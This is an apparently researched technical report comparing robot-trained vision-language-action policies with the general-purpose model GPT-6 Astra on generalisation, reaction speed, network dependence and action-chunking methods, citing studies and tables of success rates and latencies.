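A proper test of generalisation needs two success rates, one in familiar conditions and one in changed conditions, with enough trials to tell them apart. Few robot studies have both. The most careful one compares two kinds of robot-trained policy but tests no general-purpose model.

### Toyota's test of pretraining

In July 2025 a team at the Toyota Research Institute published *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. A large behavior model is a single policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. Toyota's version resembles a VLA with a small language component. It was trained on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations from public data and more than 500 of the team's own tasks.

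The team compared three policies with the same network design: a pretrained model, the same model fine-tuned (trained further) on one task, and a specialist trained from scratch on only that task. They ran 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Judges of the real trials did not know which policy was running, and the policies ran in random order. Each policy made 50 attempts per task and condition on the real robots, or 200 in simulation.

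To change the conditions in simulation, the team altered the lighting, the camera positions and the colours and textures of objects, and sometimes added clutter. On real robots they moved the task to a different robot station, or brought in new versions of the objects along with clutter. For 16 simulated tasks that had been part of the pretraining, the fine-tuned model compared with the specialist as follows:

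| Fine-tuned model against specialist | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | 3 tasks | 10 tasks |
| No clear difference | 12 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Clearly worse | 1 task | 1 task |

Both kinds of policy succeeded less often on most tasks when conditions changed, but the specialists' success rates fell more. The two would have looked nearly equal in a test with only familiar conditions.

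The advantage also depended on fine-tuning. Without it, the pretrained model was never clearly better than the specialist in eight real-robot comparisons, and it was clearly worse in three. The Toyota team suspects that the small language component was part of the cause, because the model did not follow instructions reliably. After the evaluation, they also found that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. A smaller follow-up in simulation suggested that fixing the error made little difference in familiar conditions but improved results in changed ones.

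For tasks that were missing from the pretraining, the main benefit was that the fine-tuned model needed only a third to a fifth as many demonstrations to match specialists. In a real-world test of setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than a specialist trained on all of them, which never completed the task. More pretraining data helped most when demonstrations of the new task were scarce. A factory with one job and thousands of demonstrations of it would therefore gain less from pretraining than a workshop that gets a new job every week.

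The fine-tuned model also failed oddly on a task that involved turning a cup upside down. In familiar simulated conditions it succeeded in only about a third of its 200 attempts, and in 89 of them the robot never left its starting position. The team did not repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance between training runs, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. All the real robots were of one type, so the results do not extend to other types.

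Rivière and Denain treat the Toyota result as early evidence that robotics is going through the shift that language models went through last decade, when adapting a pretrained model became better than training one from scratch. Their survey for the research group Epoch AI, *Where Autonomy Works*, dates from February 2026, seven months before Astra, and covers 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer to new objects and places. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting.

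Laundry and tidying were the exceptions among household tasks. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, and it tidied new homes almost as well as a version trained in those homes. A later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Other variations remained untested, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full rather than nearly empty, or food dried onto a plate.

### Toloka's comparison of Astra and a classical pipeline

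*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes an October experiment at the data company Toloka that ran a general-purpose model and a specialised pipeline on the same two-armed Trossen robot. The experiment had two tests of 20 fixed scenes each. In the easier test, the robot had to put the only object into the only container. In the harder one, it had to pick the named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers.

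On the harder test, Astra succeeded in 18 of 20 scenes (90%) when it steered the arms itself from camera images, while the classical pipeline succeeded in 6 of 20 (30%). The gap is too large to put down to chance, but 20 trials leave its exact size uncertain. Astra's true success rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%, and the pipeline's from about 12% to 54%.

The pipeline was a weak baseline. Astra wrote it in a couple of evenings under one engineer's direction, whereas Toropov estimates that such a system used to take several engineers several months. It located objects with SAM 3, a neural network that outlines objects in an image, then built a 3D scene and planned the arm's path. Even with one object and one container, it succeeded only 60% of the time. The test shows that Astra's steering beats a pipeline that Astra can write quickly. A team that spent months on grips and special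 cases would probably have narrowed the gap.

The pipeline was good at finding the right object, even though Toloka called this an object-selection test. It failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, because its code had to cover each case in advance and nobody had anticipated those shapes. Astra could look at a clamp and work out a grip on the spot.

Toropov also had models choose from a fixed set of movements based on text descriptions. Astra then succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier test, and Jev, a classifier model, never succeeded. Astra's knowledge of objects was the same in both arrangements, so it seems to have helped only when Astra could also fit the movement to the object.

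Toloka did not report a VLA's score on these scenes, but in Toropov's experience, teaching a VLA to find an object by name is much harder than adding a separate network to do it. This is consistent with the Toyota team's suspicion about the language component of their own model.

### Moving to a different robot

Changing the robot's body is the hardest of the five changes for a robot-trained policy, because the same output can produce a different movement on a different arm. *RACAS* (Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether language models could avoid this problem by using one agent system to control three very different robots: a wheeled Clearpath Dingo, an underwater vehicle, and a jointed limb whose design was too new for the models to have read about.

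At each step, a language model writes a question about the scene. Vision-language models answer it from the camera images, and the first model then picks one action from a short list, such as "move forwards" or "rotate left". Another language model keeps notes on what the robot has seen. To switch robots, a person writes three text files that describe the robot, list the actions and state the task, without retraining any model. The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which are much older than Astra.

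| Robot and task | Runs | Average steps | Fewest possible | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limb: bring a fire extinguisher into view | 30 | 9.6 | 3 | 22.1 |
| Wheeled robot: reach an extinguisher (simulated) | 10 | 16.4 | 10 | 25 (the limit) |
| Wheeled robot: reach an extinguisher (real) | 10 | 25.8 | 7 | Unsafe to try |
| Underwater vehicle: reach a box in a small tank | 10 | 14.0 | 5 | Unsafe to try |
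| Underwater vehicle: reach boxes in a pool | 5 | 19.2 | About 5 | Unsafe to try |

The system solved every task on every robot, but the tasks only involved finding something and, in most cases, approaching it. None required the robot to pick anything up. The robot spent most of its steps searching, and it headed almost straight for the target once it came into view. The short action lists also hid most of the differences between the robots' bodies. For the underwater vehicle, for instance, the team had set the strength of each thrust and fixed its length at two seconds. The limb's cameras had such low resolution that the researchers added software to enlarge the images. Ashley and colleagues present the system as a way to prototype quickly, and they expect production use to need a custom-built one, partly because language models do not behave identically from run to run.

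By October, Astra had extended this kind of transfer to manipulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* covered eight robot set-ups. People wrote most of the descriptions Astra worked from, but Astra wrote its own for a wheeled two-armed robot. It read the manufacturer's documentation and queried the sensors and controllers before the robot moved, and every later session started from the resulting profile. *VICTR* also found that Astra understood directions and arm movements on a robot it had never trained on.

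Robot-trained models are also becoming less tied to one body. topicqueue, in *Gemini Robotics Released One Policy From Feet to Fingertips*, reported that Google DeepMind ran a single trained version of Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA, on three different robots. Sharing one set of weights removes the need for a separate model for each robot, but it does not show that the model can control a robot that was absent from its training data.

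In all of the general-purpose examples, the robot came with software that already controlled its motors. When Berman and colleagues made models drive a humanoid's joints directly, none got it up from the floor. A general-purpose model can therefore switch easily between robots that already have low-level control software, but it does little to reduce the work of developing that software for a new robot.

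### What broad knowledge can and cannot do

The usual argument for general-purpose models is that training on text, images and code prepares them for almost anything. The evidence supports this for recognising objects. In the *VICTR* pilot, Astra always identified the relevant objects and what each was for, on tasks it had not seen. Demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, which the researchers attribute to Astra already being able to work out the plan from the instruction and the current image.

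When a robot in SenseTime's study knocked the bowl it was meant to fill, Astra detected that the bowl had moved and replanned. An open-loop pipeline would have aimed at the old position.

Astra can sometimes also learn a task from a single example. Huxiu described a September experiment in which a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing a new task and gave Astra the video. Astra then did the task with a robot arm on its first try. One success in a social media video is weak evidence, but a VLA would normally need many recordings made on the robot itself.

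A model can identify what an object is for but misjudge how it moves. In SenseTime's simulated apartment, Astra kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap that it needed to turn, while the sink overflowed. It also opened a refrigerator to get bacon, but the door it was holding with one arm blocked the other arm from the shelf, and the door swung shut when Astra let go to reach in. Astra had planned for the gripper and the handle but not for where the rest of the robot needed to stand. On the benchmarks where Astra did best, demonstrations had shown both how the objects moved and where the robot should stand. Adapting those demonstrations worked well for small differences, such as a work surface 4 to 5 cm higher or lower than in the recording, but helped less as the tasks differed more.

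Contact is a harder limit, because a camera image often cannot show whether two objects are touching in the right way. In a RoboDojo mug-hanging task, Astra treated a mug as hung because its handle overlapped the peg in the image. The peg had not gone through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table.

Robot training does not automatically fix this either. *T-Rex* (June 2026) compared policies on 12 tasks that depend on touch, such as screwing in a light bulb, with 16 attempts per task. Pretrained VLAs without touch sensing failed at fine adjustments during contact. Small policies trained from scratch on 100 demonstrations did worse on every task, even though they were designed for this kind of work. The best policy combined large-scale pretraining with touch sensing and beat the next best by more than 30%.

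There is evidence that robots don't need touch sensing. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges recalls expecting inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots learned both tasks with cameras alone, from hundreds of demonstrations, but this probably made them less flexible. Rivière and Denain point out that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. The company did not show that the skill transferred to other locks, and its success rate across the challenges averaged about 52%.

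Demonstrations can teach a robot to open one lock precisely, while a model with general knowledge can identify any lock but still lack the precision to open it. That makes a division of labour attractive, and Huxiu reported in October that most people at the robotics conference IROS 2026 expected general-purpose and robot-specific models each to keep a role.

### Why a fixed workplace needs less flexibility

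The most reliable manipulation robots in Rivière and Denain's survey work in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Roboticists they interviewed estimated that such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. These informed estimates are weaker evidence than trials that count failures, but companies would be unlikely to keep using robots that dropped one item in ten.

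Warehouse robots handle thousands of types of object and regularly encounter new ones, but they don't face the other four kinds of change. Each robot does one task, in one place, with one body, and nobody gives it instructions in new words. Vulcan works in an area without people and can move only a little in any direction. Stretch needs an employee to bring it to the right spot. When Vulcan encounters an item it cannot handle, it calls a person, so its engineers never had to solve the rarest cases.

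A small difference in reliability matters a great deal at this scale. Suppose a site handles 10,000 items a day and each failure takes a person one minute to fix. At 99% reliability, the failures take 100 minutes of work a day. At 90%, which is Astra's rate in the Toloka test, they take almost 17 hours. These numbers are only an illustration, and the tasks are not the same. For a warehouse that never changes, the ability to cope with a new kitchen would not make up for the extra work.

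Controlled conditions can make even difficult contact tasks manageable. The battery maker CATL reports 99% reliability, at human speed, for humanoids that insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs. Astra failed all 11 of its plug insertions in SenseTime's study. The two results aren't directly comparable, but CATL's robots handle the same few connectors in the same place all day, whereas Astra had no practice with its plugs. Repetition also helps learned policies with soft materials. A system from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed quality checks, but the towels were nearly uniform, unlike household laundry.

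Homes are at the other extreme because people buy new pans, change the duvet and rearrange the furniture. Rivière and Denain argue that nobody would want to retrain a robot each time. A controller that needs only a new instruction would be most useful there, although it would also face many unfamiliar taps and refrigerator doors.

Some small manufacturers change products too often to justify a custom assembly line. For them, quick setup for each new job can matter more than the last few percentage points of reliability. If a batch is 200 parts and a specialised pipeline takes weeks to build, a general-purpose model that places 90% of the parts correctly on the first afternoon may be the better choice, as long as a dropped part does no harm and no part has to be pressed into a tight fit.

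## How quickly must a controller react, and how quickly does each kind answer?

How quickly a controller must react depends on how quickly the situation changes. A robot balancing on legs needs dozens of commands a second, while an arm tidying a still table can wait a minute for the next one without failing. Feedback controllers and small walking policies are fast enough for balancing, and the quicker VLAs respond in about a tenth of a second. In tests from September to November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its successor typically took 10 to 50 seconds per decision, which is fast enough only when nothing else is moving.

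### Why a late command is a wrong command

Every command is based on a past state of the world. If a cup slides along a conveyor at 10 cm a second and the controller takes half a second to respond, a gripper aimed at the cup's last observed position closes 5 cm behind it.

The robot's own movement causes the same problem. The distance it travels before it can react to a new image is its speed multiplied by the latency. For a gripper moving at 0.5 metres a second:

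| Latency | Distance travelled unseeing | Highest speed that keeps this to 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (a quick VLA) | 5 cm | 10 cm a second |
| 5 seconds (a quick answer from a general-purpose model) | 2.5 m | 2 mm a second |
| 32 seconds (a typical decision by GPT-6 Astra) | 16 m | 0.3 mm a second |

An arm that moves five centimetres before the model responds can knock over a cup. Two and a half metres is further than most robot arms can reach, so it would not be sensible to let an arm keep moving that long on one image. Instead, the model commands a short move, the arm stops, and the model receives new images. This prevents most collisions but makes the robot slow. In October, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* reported that Astra took 7.8 minutes per episode on LIBERO-Plus, a variant of the LIBERO benchmark. That was about nine times as long as a family of specialised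 models took, although the test settings differed. On real robots, repeated attempts made some tasks take about 20 minutes.

A controller's delay does no harm if the scene stays still, but it can when objects move. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLALagBench*, using four LIBERO tasks that three VLAs already completed almost every time. They moved the target object around a closed path and added delays of up to 250 milliseconds (ms), with 200 trials per condition. With the target almost still, a 200 ms delay lowered the success rate of the VLA π0.5 by only a few percentage points. With a plate moving at 10 cm a second, a 100 ms delay cut its success at setting a bowl on the plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking up a bowl from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74%.

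The delay meant that the robot acted on out-of-date images. In an extra 200 ms the plate moves 2 cm, and the bowl had to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre. The arm also stood still while the model computed. In a task where the robot dropped a package into a moving basket, these pauses cut the arm's average approach speed by 34%, so it fell behind. Out-of-date images mattered much less in that task because the basket's opening was 12 cm wide.

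Wen and colleagues found that a delay acts much like a faster target, and they fitted a formula for it:

equivalent speed = actual speed × (1 + *a* × relative increase in image age + *b* × pause time ÷ movement time)

For π0.5 and the plate, *a* is 0.33 and *b* is 0.32. The robot makes five movements per image at 20 Hz, so even with no delay the average movement relies on an image 100 ms old. A 200 ms delay triples that age, a relative increase of 2. It also adds four steps of waiting to every five steps of movement, a ratio of 0.8. The multiplier is therefore 1 + 0.66 + 0.26, or about 1.9, so the delay makes the plate as hard to hit as one moving almost twice as fast. The formula predicted π0.5's success rates to within about six percentage points, but it worked less well for GR00T N1.7, another VLA. It covers delays of up to 250 ms, so it isn't reliable for a delay of 30 seconds, in which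 the plate would go round its loop about five times.

### Where the time goes

The delay between a change in the world and the robot's response to it is a sum:

delay = capture + network + reading the input + generating the output + execution

Capture is the time spent taking the images and converting them to the form the model needs. The network term applies when the model runs on another computer. The model then processes the images and text and generates its answer, and the machine carries out the command. Strictly, latency ends when the command is sent, but the sum includes execution because a cup is safe only once the gripper has moved.

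*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) calculates network time as the connection's basic delay plus the amount of data divided by the bandwidth. Using its figures for a 4G mobile connection (25 ms and 19 megabits a second for uploads), a megabyte of images takes about 0.45 seconds to send. Over Wi-Fi 7, it takes less than 0.01 seconds.

Network delay matters far more for a VLA than for a general-purpose model. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a small VLA on a data-centre chip computes its answer in about 3 ms, but that the total rises to 273 ms over 4G to a distant data centre. The same 270 ms of network delay would lengthen a 14-second answer from Astra by about 2%. Isola attributes the latency of general-purpose models to both slow thinking and limited internet speed, but on these numbers slow thinking accounts for almost all of it.

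The time to generate an output is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 VLAs on the Jetson AGX Thor, an on-board computer for robots. Generating the movements was the longest stage in 14 of 19 configurations. VLA-0 writes its movements as ordinary decimal numbers, which takes 208 tokens (small pieces of text) and 6.3 seconds. GR00T N1.7 is about the same size, but it refines a whole action chunk in a few passes and takes 119 ms. Parameter count explained at most 15% of the variation in speed.

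Two of the VLAs reason in words before they act, and this reasoning took about 91% of their time. General-purpose models have the same problem on a larger scale. Astra's command may be only a position and a gripper opening, but a long stretch of reasoning can precede it.

Most published latencies leave out the time a robot takes to carry out an action. *ActionUNet* (2026) warns that its own figures cover only the model's computation, whereas a real robot also needs time to move its joints and close its gripper, and has to stay within speed limits. A RoboMME task called StopCube may show the effect of this delay. The robot has to press a button at the moment a sliding cube reaches its target, so the controller must start the press early enough for the arm to reach the button. The simulator paused while Astra computed, so computation time could not make the press late, yet in 11 of Astra's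 23 failures the press came after the cube had arrived. However, *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* does not rule out that Astra miscounted the cube's arrivals.

### Control rate is a different number

*SkipVLA* (2026) splits the time a robot takes into two parts, one set by the control rate and the other by the latency. If the robot waits for every answer:

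total time = number of movements ÷ control rate + number of model calls × latency

Suppose a task needs 150 movements at 15 Hz, and the model outputs them in action chunks of 15. The movement takes 10 seconds and needs ten model calls. With a latency of 0.1 seconds per call, the task takes 11 seconds. With a latency of 30 seconds per call, it takes more than five minutes at the same control rate.

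A high control rate can therefore make a demonstration of walking look faster than it was. In September, Huxiu described an experiment in which Astra chose joint positions for a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1 at 50 Hz. Each command took one model call, and the simulator paused until the answer arrived, so 250 calls produced about five seconds of walking. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, also from September, Astra planned a humanoid's movements in short sequences, so 250 calls covered 30 seconds of movement. Those calls averaged 39.9 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. A specialised planner called PASSAGE took about 0.08 seconds per plan. None of Astra's five attempts at the course reached the goal.

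### How fast different jobs need commands

| Job | Typical rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Holding each joint at its target | 500 Hz | The Galbot team's humanoid simulations |
| Balancing on legs | 50 to 83 Hz | Galbot's walking controllers and Anthropic's estimate |
| Handling an object with fingers | 30 to 50 Hz | Galbot's tests with robot hands |
| Meeting a moving object | 20 Hz, with a latency well under 0.1 seconds | Wen and colleagues |
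| Moving an arm in a still scene | No minimum | Wen and colleagues |
| Choosing the next step | Once per step | Systems that use a large model as a planner |

Researchers chose most of these rates because they worked, and a robot does not necessarily fail below them. Jiang and colleagues call 10 Hz acceptable and 100 Hz high performance for a VLA, but they based those figures on the frame rates of ordinary cameras. Wen and colleagues point out that basing the figures on cameras does not show how a rate affects success. Their own experiments show that effect, but only for four tasks.

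Balance is demanding because a falling body speeds up. A robot can be roughly approximated as a stiff pole standing on its end. If its centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor and it starts at rest, leaning by one degree, it still leans by only about one degree after a tenth of a second, but by about 17 degrees after a second. Walking needs faster corrections than this suggests, because every footstep abruptly changes the forces on the body.

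In July, Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 ms. Language models without extended reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4 a second, roughly 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulator during these tests. The estimate applies when the model commands the joints itself. Galbot's walking controllers need to run at only 50 Hz because a lower-level 500 Hz loop holds the joints in place.

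Contact also requires quick reactions, because when a plug touches the edge of a socket, the force on it builds up within a few millimetres of movement. A fast control loop at the joints can soften the contact, but it does not guide the plug into the socket.

Choosing the next step can be much slower. In *GT-VLA* (2026), a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plans once per task and gives guidance once per skill, such as picking up an object. Smaller models on a local computer then take over and need only tens of milliseconds. Several seconds between decisions is fine for putting away dishes, but not when the choice itself is urgent, as with the egg that charred in SenseTime's simulated apartment.

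### How fast each kind answers

| Controller | Hardware | Date | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback controller at the joints | Simulated humanoid | September 2026 | One command every 2 ms |
| Small walking policy | Simulated humanoid | September 2026 | One command every 20 ms |
| GR00T N1.7 (VLA) | Jetson AGX Thor | October 2026 | 119 ms, or 46 ms with optimised software |
| π0.5 (VLA) | Jetson AGX Thor | October 2026 | 318 ms, or 44 ms with optimised software |
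| Claude and other models, no reasoning, with images | Cloud | July 2026 | Usually 5 to 15 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, high reasoning | Cloud | July 2026 | Usually 15 to 60 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, planning a humanoid's movements | Cloud | September 2026 | 39.9 seconds on average |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning, on RoboMME | Cloud | October 2026 | 18.3 seconds on average |
| GPT-6 Astra, on 74 manipulation tasks | Cloud | November 2026 | 31.9 seconds (median) |
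| GPT-6.2 Astra, on the Ember-0 benchmark | Cloud | November 2026 | About 10 seconds |

The July figures are rough because Berman and colleagues took them from the logs of shared computers rather than from a formal latency study. The Astra rows also come from different tasks and reasoning settings, so they don't show a steady trend. Even so, Astra was far better at controlling robots than the models Anthropic tested in July, but it answered no faster than they did with reasoning switched on. GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered in ten seconds, is the first sign of a faster successor, but it is still about a hundred times slower than a fast VLA.

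*AgentRoboCritic* provides the best like-for-like comparison, timing Astra and π0.5 on the same 74 simulated tasks. It measured the time from a finished request for observations to the next action, including any further sensor readings that Astra requested. The median was 31.9 seconds for Astra and 0.11 seconds for π0.5, a factor of about 290. For whole tasks the gap is much smaller, about nine times on LIBERO-Plus, presumably because each of Astra's decisions moves the robot farther and the robot needs time to move under either controller.

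Reasoning less makes a model faster, but not nearly fast enough. In July, models usually took at least five seconds to answer from one or two images, even without reasoning. In those tests, Berman and colleagues found that extra reasoning made no major difference to how well Claude models handled objects. Those models rarely completed a task, however, so the finding may not apply to Astra.

VLAs can also be too slow. Only 10 of the 19 configurations that Xu and colleagues tested on the Jetson produced movements as fast as LIBERO's 20 Hz controller uses them. The optimised versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are fast, but the other models in the study do not yet have equivalent software.

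### Why the slowest answers matter more than the average

A robot has to cope with slow answers as well as typical ones. Across Astra's 7,563 calls on RoboMME, half of the answers took 14 seconds or less to generate, but one in ten took more than 33 seconds, one in twenty took more than 45, and the slowest took 77. In an episode with ten calls, the chance that at least one answer takes more than 45 seconds is about 40%, if slow answers occur independently.

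If a robot has 14 seconds of movements to carry out while it waits for the next answer, it will run out half of the time. Covering 95% of answers would take 45 seconds of movements planned from a single image, and the scene could change a lot in that time. Stopping when the movements run out is safer, but the robot will still wait more than 45 seconds for one in twenty answers.

VLA response times are much more predictable. *FreshVLA* (2026) reported a median of 85 ms per call for a VLA on an NVIDIA H200 data-centre chip, with 95% of calls taking less than 88 ms. An engineer can plan around a delay this consistent, even if it is longer than ideal.

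One reason for the difference is that the VLA in *FreshVLA* does a fixed amount of work per call, while a general-purpose model may reason for longer about some scenes than others. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of this in four VLA configurations whose output length depends on the scene. The latency of these configurations varied by 12% to 122% across 24 images from one episode. Shared cloud servers add further variation because other customers' requests compete for the same chips. If a confusing scene makes a model reason for longer, its slowest answers may come when the robot most needs a quick one.

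### When the connection fails

When a cloud-run controller loses its connection, the robot receives no new commands, and its onboard software determines what happens next. If the last command was a speed, such as "walk forwards at 0.15 metres a second", a robot with no other rule keeps walking and covers 4.5 metres in a 30-second outage. If the last command was a position, the robot goes there and stops.

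SenseTime's test on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid limited this risk. Each walking command from Astra lasted no more than 1.5 seconds at 0.15 metres a second, so a robot that received no further command would stop within about 23 cm. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* notes that Astra never commanded the leg joints, which the manufacturer's own controller moved. A humanoid that relied on the cloud for balance would fall over when the connection dropped.

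An arm over a table can usually stop safely. Stopping may be unsafe if the arm is pressing on something or holding a pan over a lit burner, and a car cannot simply stop in a motorway lane. Longer action chunks let a robot keep moving through a short interruption, but a gripper moving at 0.5 metres a second travels half a metre during a one-second chunk without using new camera images.

This creates a difficult choice for VLAs, because a nearby server is often faster than the robot's own computer. Wen and colleagues compared four set-ups for placing a bowl on a plate moving at 7.5 cm a second. They added typical network delays to measured computing times, and chose the best way of running π0.5 on each:

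| Where π0.5 runs | Latency | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson AGX Thor) | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Nearby server over Wi-Fi 7 | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server over 5G, five requests a second | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Distant data centre | 218 ms | 41.5% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude from similar calculations that servers outperform on-board computers except on very poor networks. Xu and colleagues favour computing on or near the robot when the wireless connection is unreliable or camera images must stay private. Both can be right, because the calculations assume a continuous connection, which a delivery robot in a lift or a mobile arm at the far end of a warehouse may not have.

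General-purpose models such as Astra run only in the cloud, so a robot that depends on one needs its own software to keep its balance, limit its force and stop safely. This software has to work without the model, because an outage can begin halfway through a movement.

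## How can a large model be made fast enough to steer a robot?

Engineers mostly make a large model fast enough by running it less often. The model plans about a second of movement at a time, or a small network controls the robot between the model's outputs. Engineers also hide the delay by computing the next plan while the robot carries out the current one, and they reduce the computation each output requires. Together, these methods let a vision-language-action model (VLA) with billions of parameters move an arm smoothly at 50 Hz. Most of the methods require access to the model's weights, so a company that reaches GPT-6 Astra over the internet can use only a few.

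### Several movements per answer

An action chunk lets a slow model drive a fast machine. The time available for each answer depends on how many movements the robot executes before it needs new ones:

time between answers = movements executed per answer ÷ control rate

If a model outputs movements in chunks of 50 and the robot carries them out at 50 Hz, the model has to run once a second. Without chunks, it would have to run every 20 ms. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) explains why 20 ms is out of reach. The VLA π0, with 3 billion parameters, needs 46 ms on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card just to process its input, before it generates any movement. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, took at least 321 ms on a data-centre chip even after being optimised for speed.

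The robot does not use new images while it executes a chunk. By the fiftieth movement, the image used to predict it is about a second old, plus the time the model took to answer. Engineers therefore often have the robot execute only the first half of each chunk and discard the rest. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a VLA called MolmoBot that predicts 16 movements and executes eight. At 15 Hz, it needs a new prediction every 0.53 seconds.

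Often there are several good ways to do a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a model that produces very short chunks may keep switching between them because it chooses again so often. A longer chunk commits the robot to one choice. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed action chunks in 2023, found in simulation that the average success rate rose from 1% with one movement per answer to 44% with 100.

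*MolmoAct 2* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, introduced an openly available vision-language-action (VLA) model that plans 10 to 30 movements and executes all of them before it computes again. Ai2 lists this as one of the model's two main weaknesses. The robot cannot adjust partway through a batch if it bumps into something, and its motion can be jerky between batches.

Planning movements in chunks does not by itself make a general-purpose model fast enough. Astra typically takes 32 seconds to answer, so a robot controlled at 50 Hz would need 1,600 movements planned from a single set of images to keep moving until the next answer. The *VICTR* pilot used chunks of one to three seconds. A robot that moves for two seconds and then waits 32 seconds is in motion about 6% of the time.

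### Computing the next chunk early

Even with a fast VLA, a robot stutters if it waits for each new chunk of movements. Black and colleagues ran π0.5 on a nearby server, where it took 76 ms to compute a chunk, and the local network added 10 to 20 ms. A robot that executes 25 movements in half a second and then waits about 90 ms stands still for roughly 15% of the time. With another 200 ms of delay, it stands still for 37% of the time. The pauses also change how the arm moves, and the model's training data contained no such pauses.

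A robot can avoid waiting for the model by requesting the next chunk before the current one runs out. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes software that keeps a queue of movements on the robot and sends new observations to a server, which can be far away. The robot continues through its queue until the next chunk arrives. This uses more computing power because the model runs more often, but it gives the robot more up-to-date plans.

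However, the new chunk may not fit the old one. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm approaching an obstacle, where the current chunk takes the gripper over the top and the new one, computed from a slightly later image, takes it underneath. Switching midway requires a violent acceleration. Averaging them is smoother but steers the gripper towards the obstacle. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that such jumps also occur when the robot waits for each new chunk, but that computing ahead makes them worse.

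Black and colleagues solved this with real-time chunking, which makes the model complete a plan that the robot has already started. Suppose a chunk has 50 movements, the robot has executed 25 of them, and the next answer will take as long as six movements:

| Position in the new chunk | What real-time chunking does |
|---|---|
| Movements 1 to 6 | Fixes them to the old plan, because the robot will have made them before the answer arrives |
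| Movements 7 to 25 | Pulls them towards the old plan, strongly at first and then less and less |
| Movements 26 to 50 | Leaves the model free, because the old plan ends here |

A formula sets the strength of the pull, which in this example is 1 for the fixed movements, 0.88 for the seventh, 0.19 for the sixteenth and almost zero for the twenty-fifth. The new images can therefore change the later movements a lot but barely affect the next few.

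π0.5 produces movements by flow matching, which refines random noise into a chunk, much as the method in *Diffusion Policy* does. At each of the five refinement steps, real-time chunking adds a correction that moves the draft closer to the old plan. Calculating the corrections raises the computing time from 76 to 97 ms, but real-time chunking requires no new training.

The three researchers work at Physical Intelligence, the company that built π0.5. They tested the method on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. They ran 480 episodes, ten for each combination of task, method and delay, and measured how much of a task the robot completed per unit of time.

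| Added delay | Robot waits for each chunk | Chunks averaged together | Real-time chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slower | Slower | Best, but not by a statistically clear margin |
| 100 ms | Slower still | Shook until the protective stop triggered | Clearly best, with no loss |
| 200 ms | Slowest | Shook until the protective stop triggered | Clearly best, with no loss |

Real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner even without counting the waiting robot's pauses, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. Its advantage in final score was large on the candle task, where a robot cannot retry after fumbling the match.

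These results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who found that an extra 100 ms sharply reduced π0.5's success at placing a bowl on a moving plate. Much of the difference comes from the scenes. A cable or a pillow stays where it is until the robot touches it, so an old image is still accurate. Real-time chunking removes the pauses but does not make the images newer. By Wen and colleagues' formula, removing the pauses from a 200 ms delay lowers the plate's equivalent speed only from 1.9 to about 1.7 times its actual speed.

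Black and colleagues tested faster action in simulation, on 12 tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing. Real-time chunking performed better under delay than the alternatives, and its lead grew as the delay increased. However, the delay can be no longer than half a chunk, which is half a second for a chunk of 50 movements at 50 Hz.

*Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) reports that real-time chunking can also produce a narrower range of movements than the original VLA. This happens when the demonstrations are non-Markovian, meaning that the right next movement depends on earlier events as well as the current image. The paper proposes training a second policy to copy the process by which the VLA generates its movements, which restores more of the range. This fix loses an advantage of real-time chunking, which works on an existing model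 without further training.

*RAVEL* (2026), also from September, addresses a different delay, the wait before the first movement. Even with chunks, the robot can't start moving until the large model has processed the images and the refinement has finished. RAVEL keeps refining a rolling set of upcoming movements while the large model updates its interpretation of the scene in the background, and it accounts for how old that interpretation is.

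### Cheaper answers

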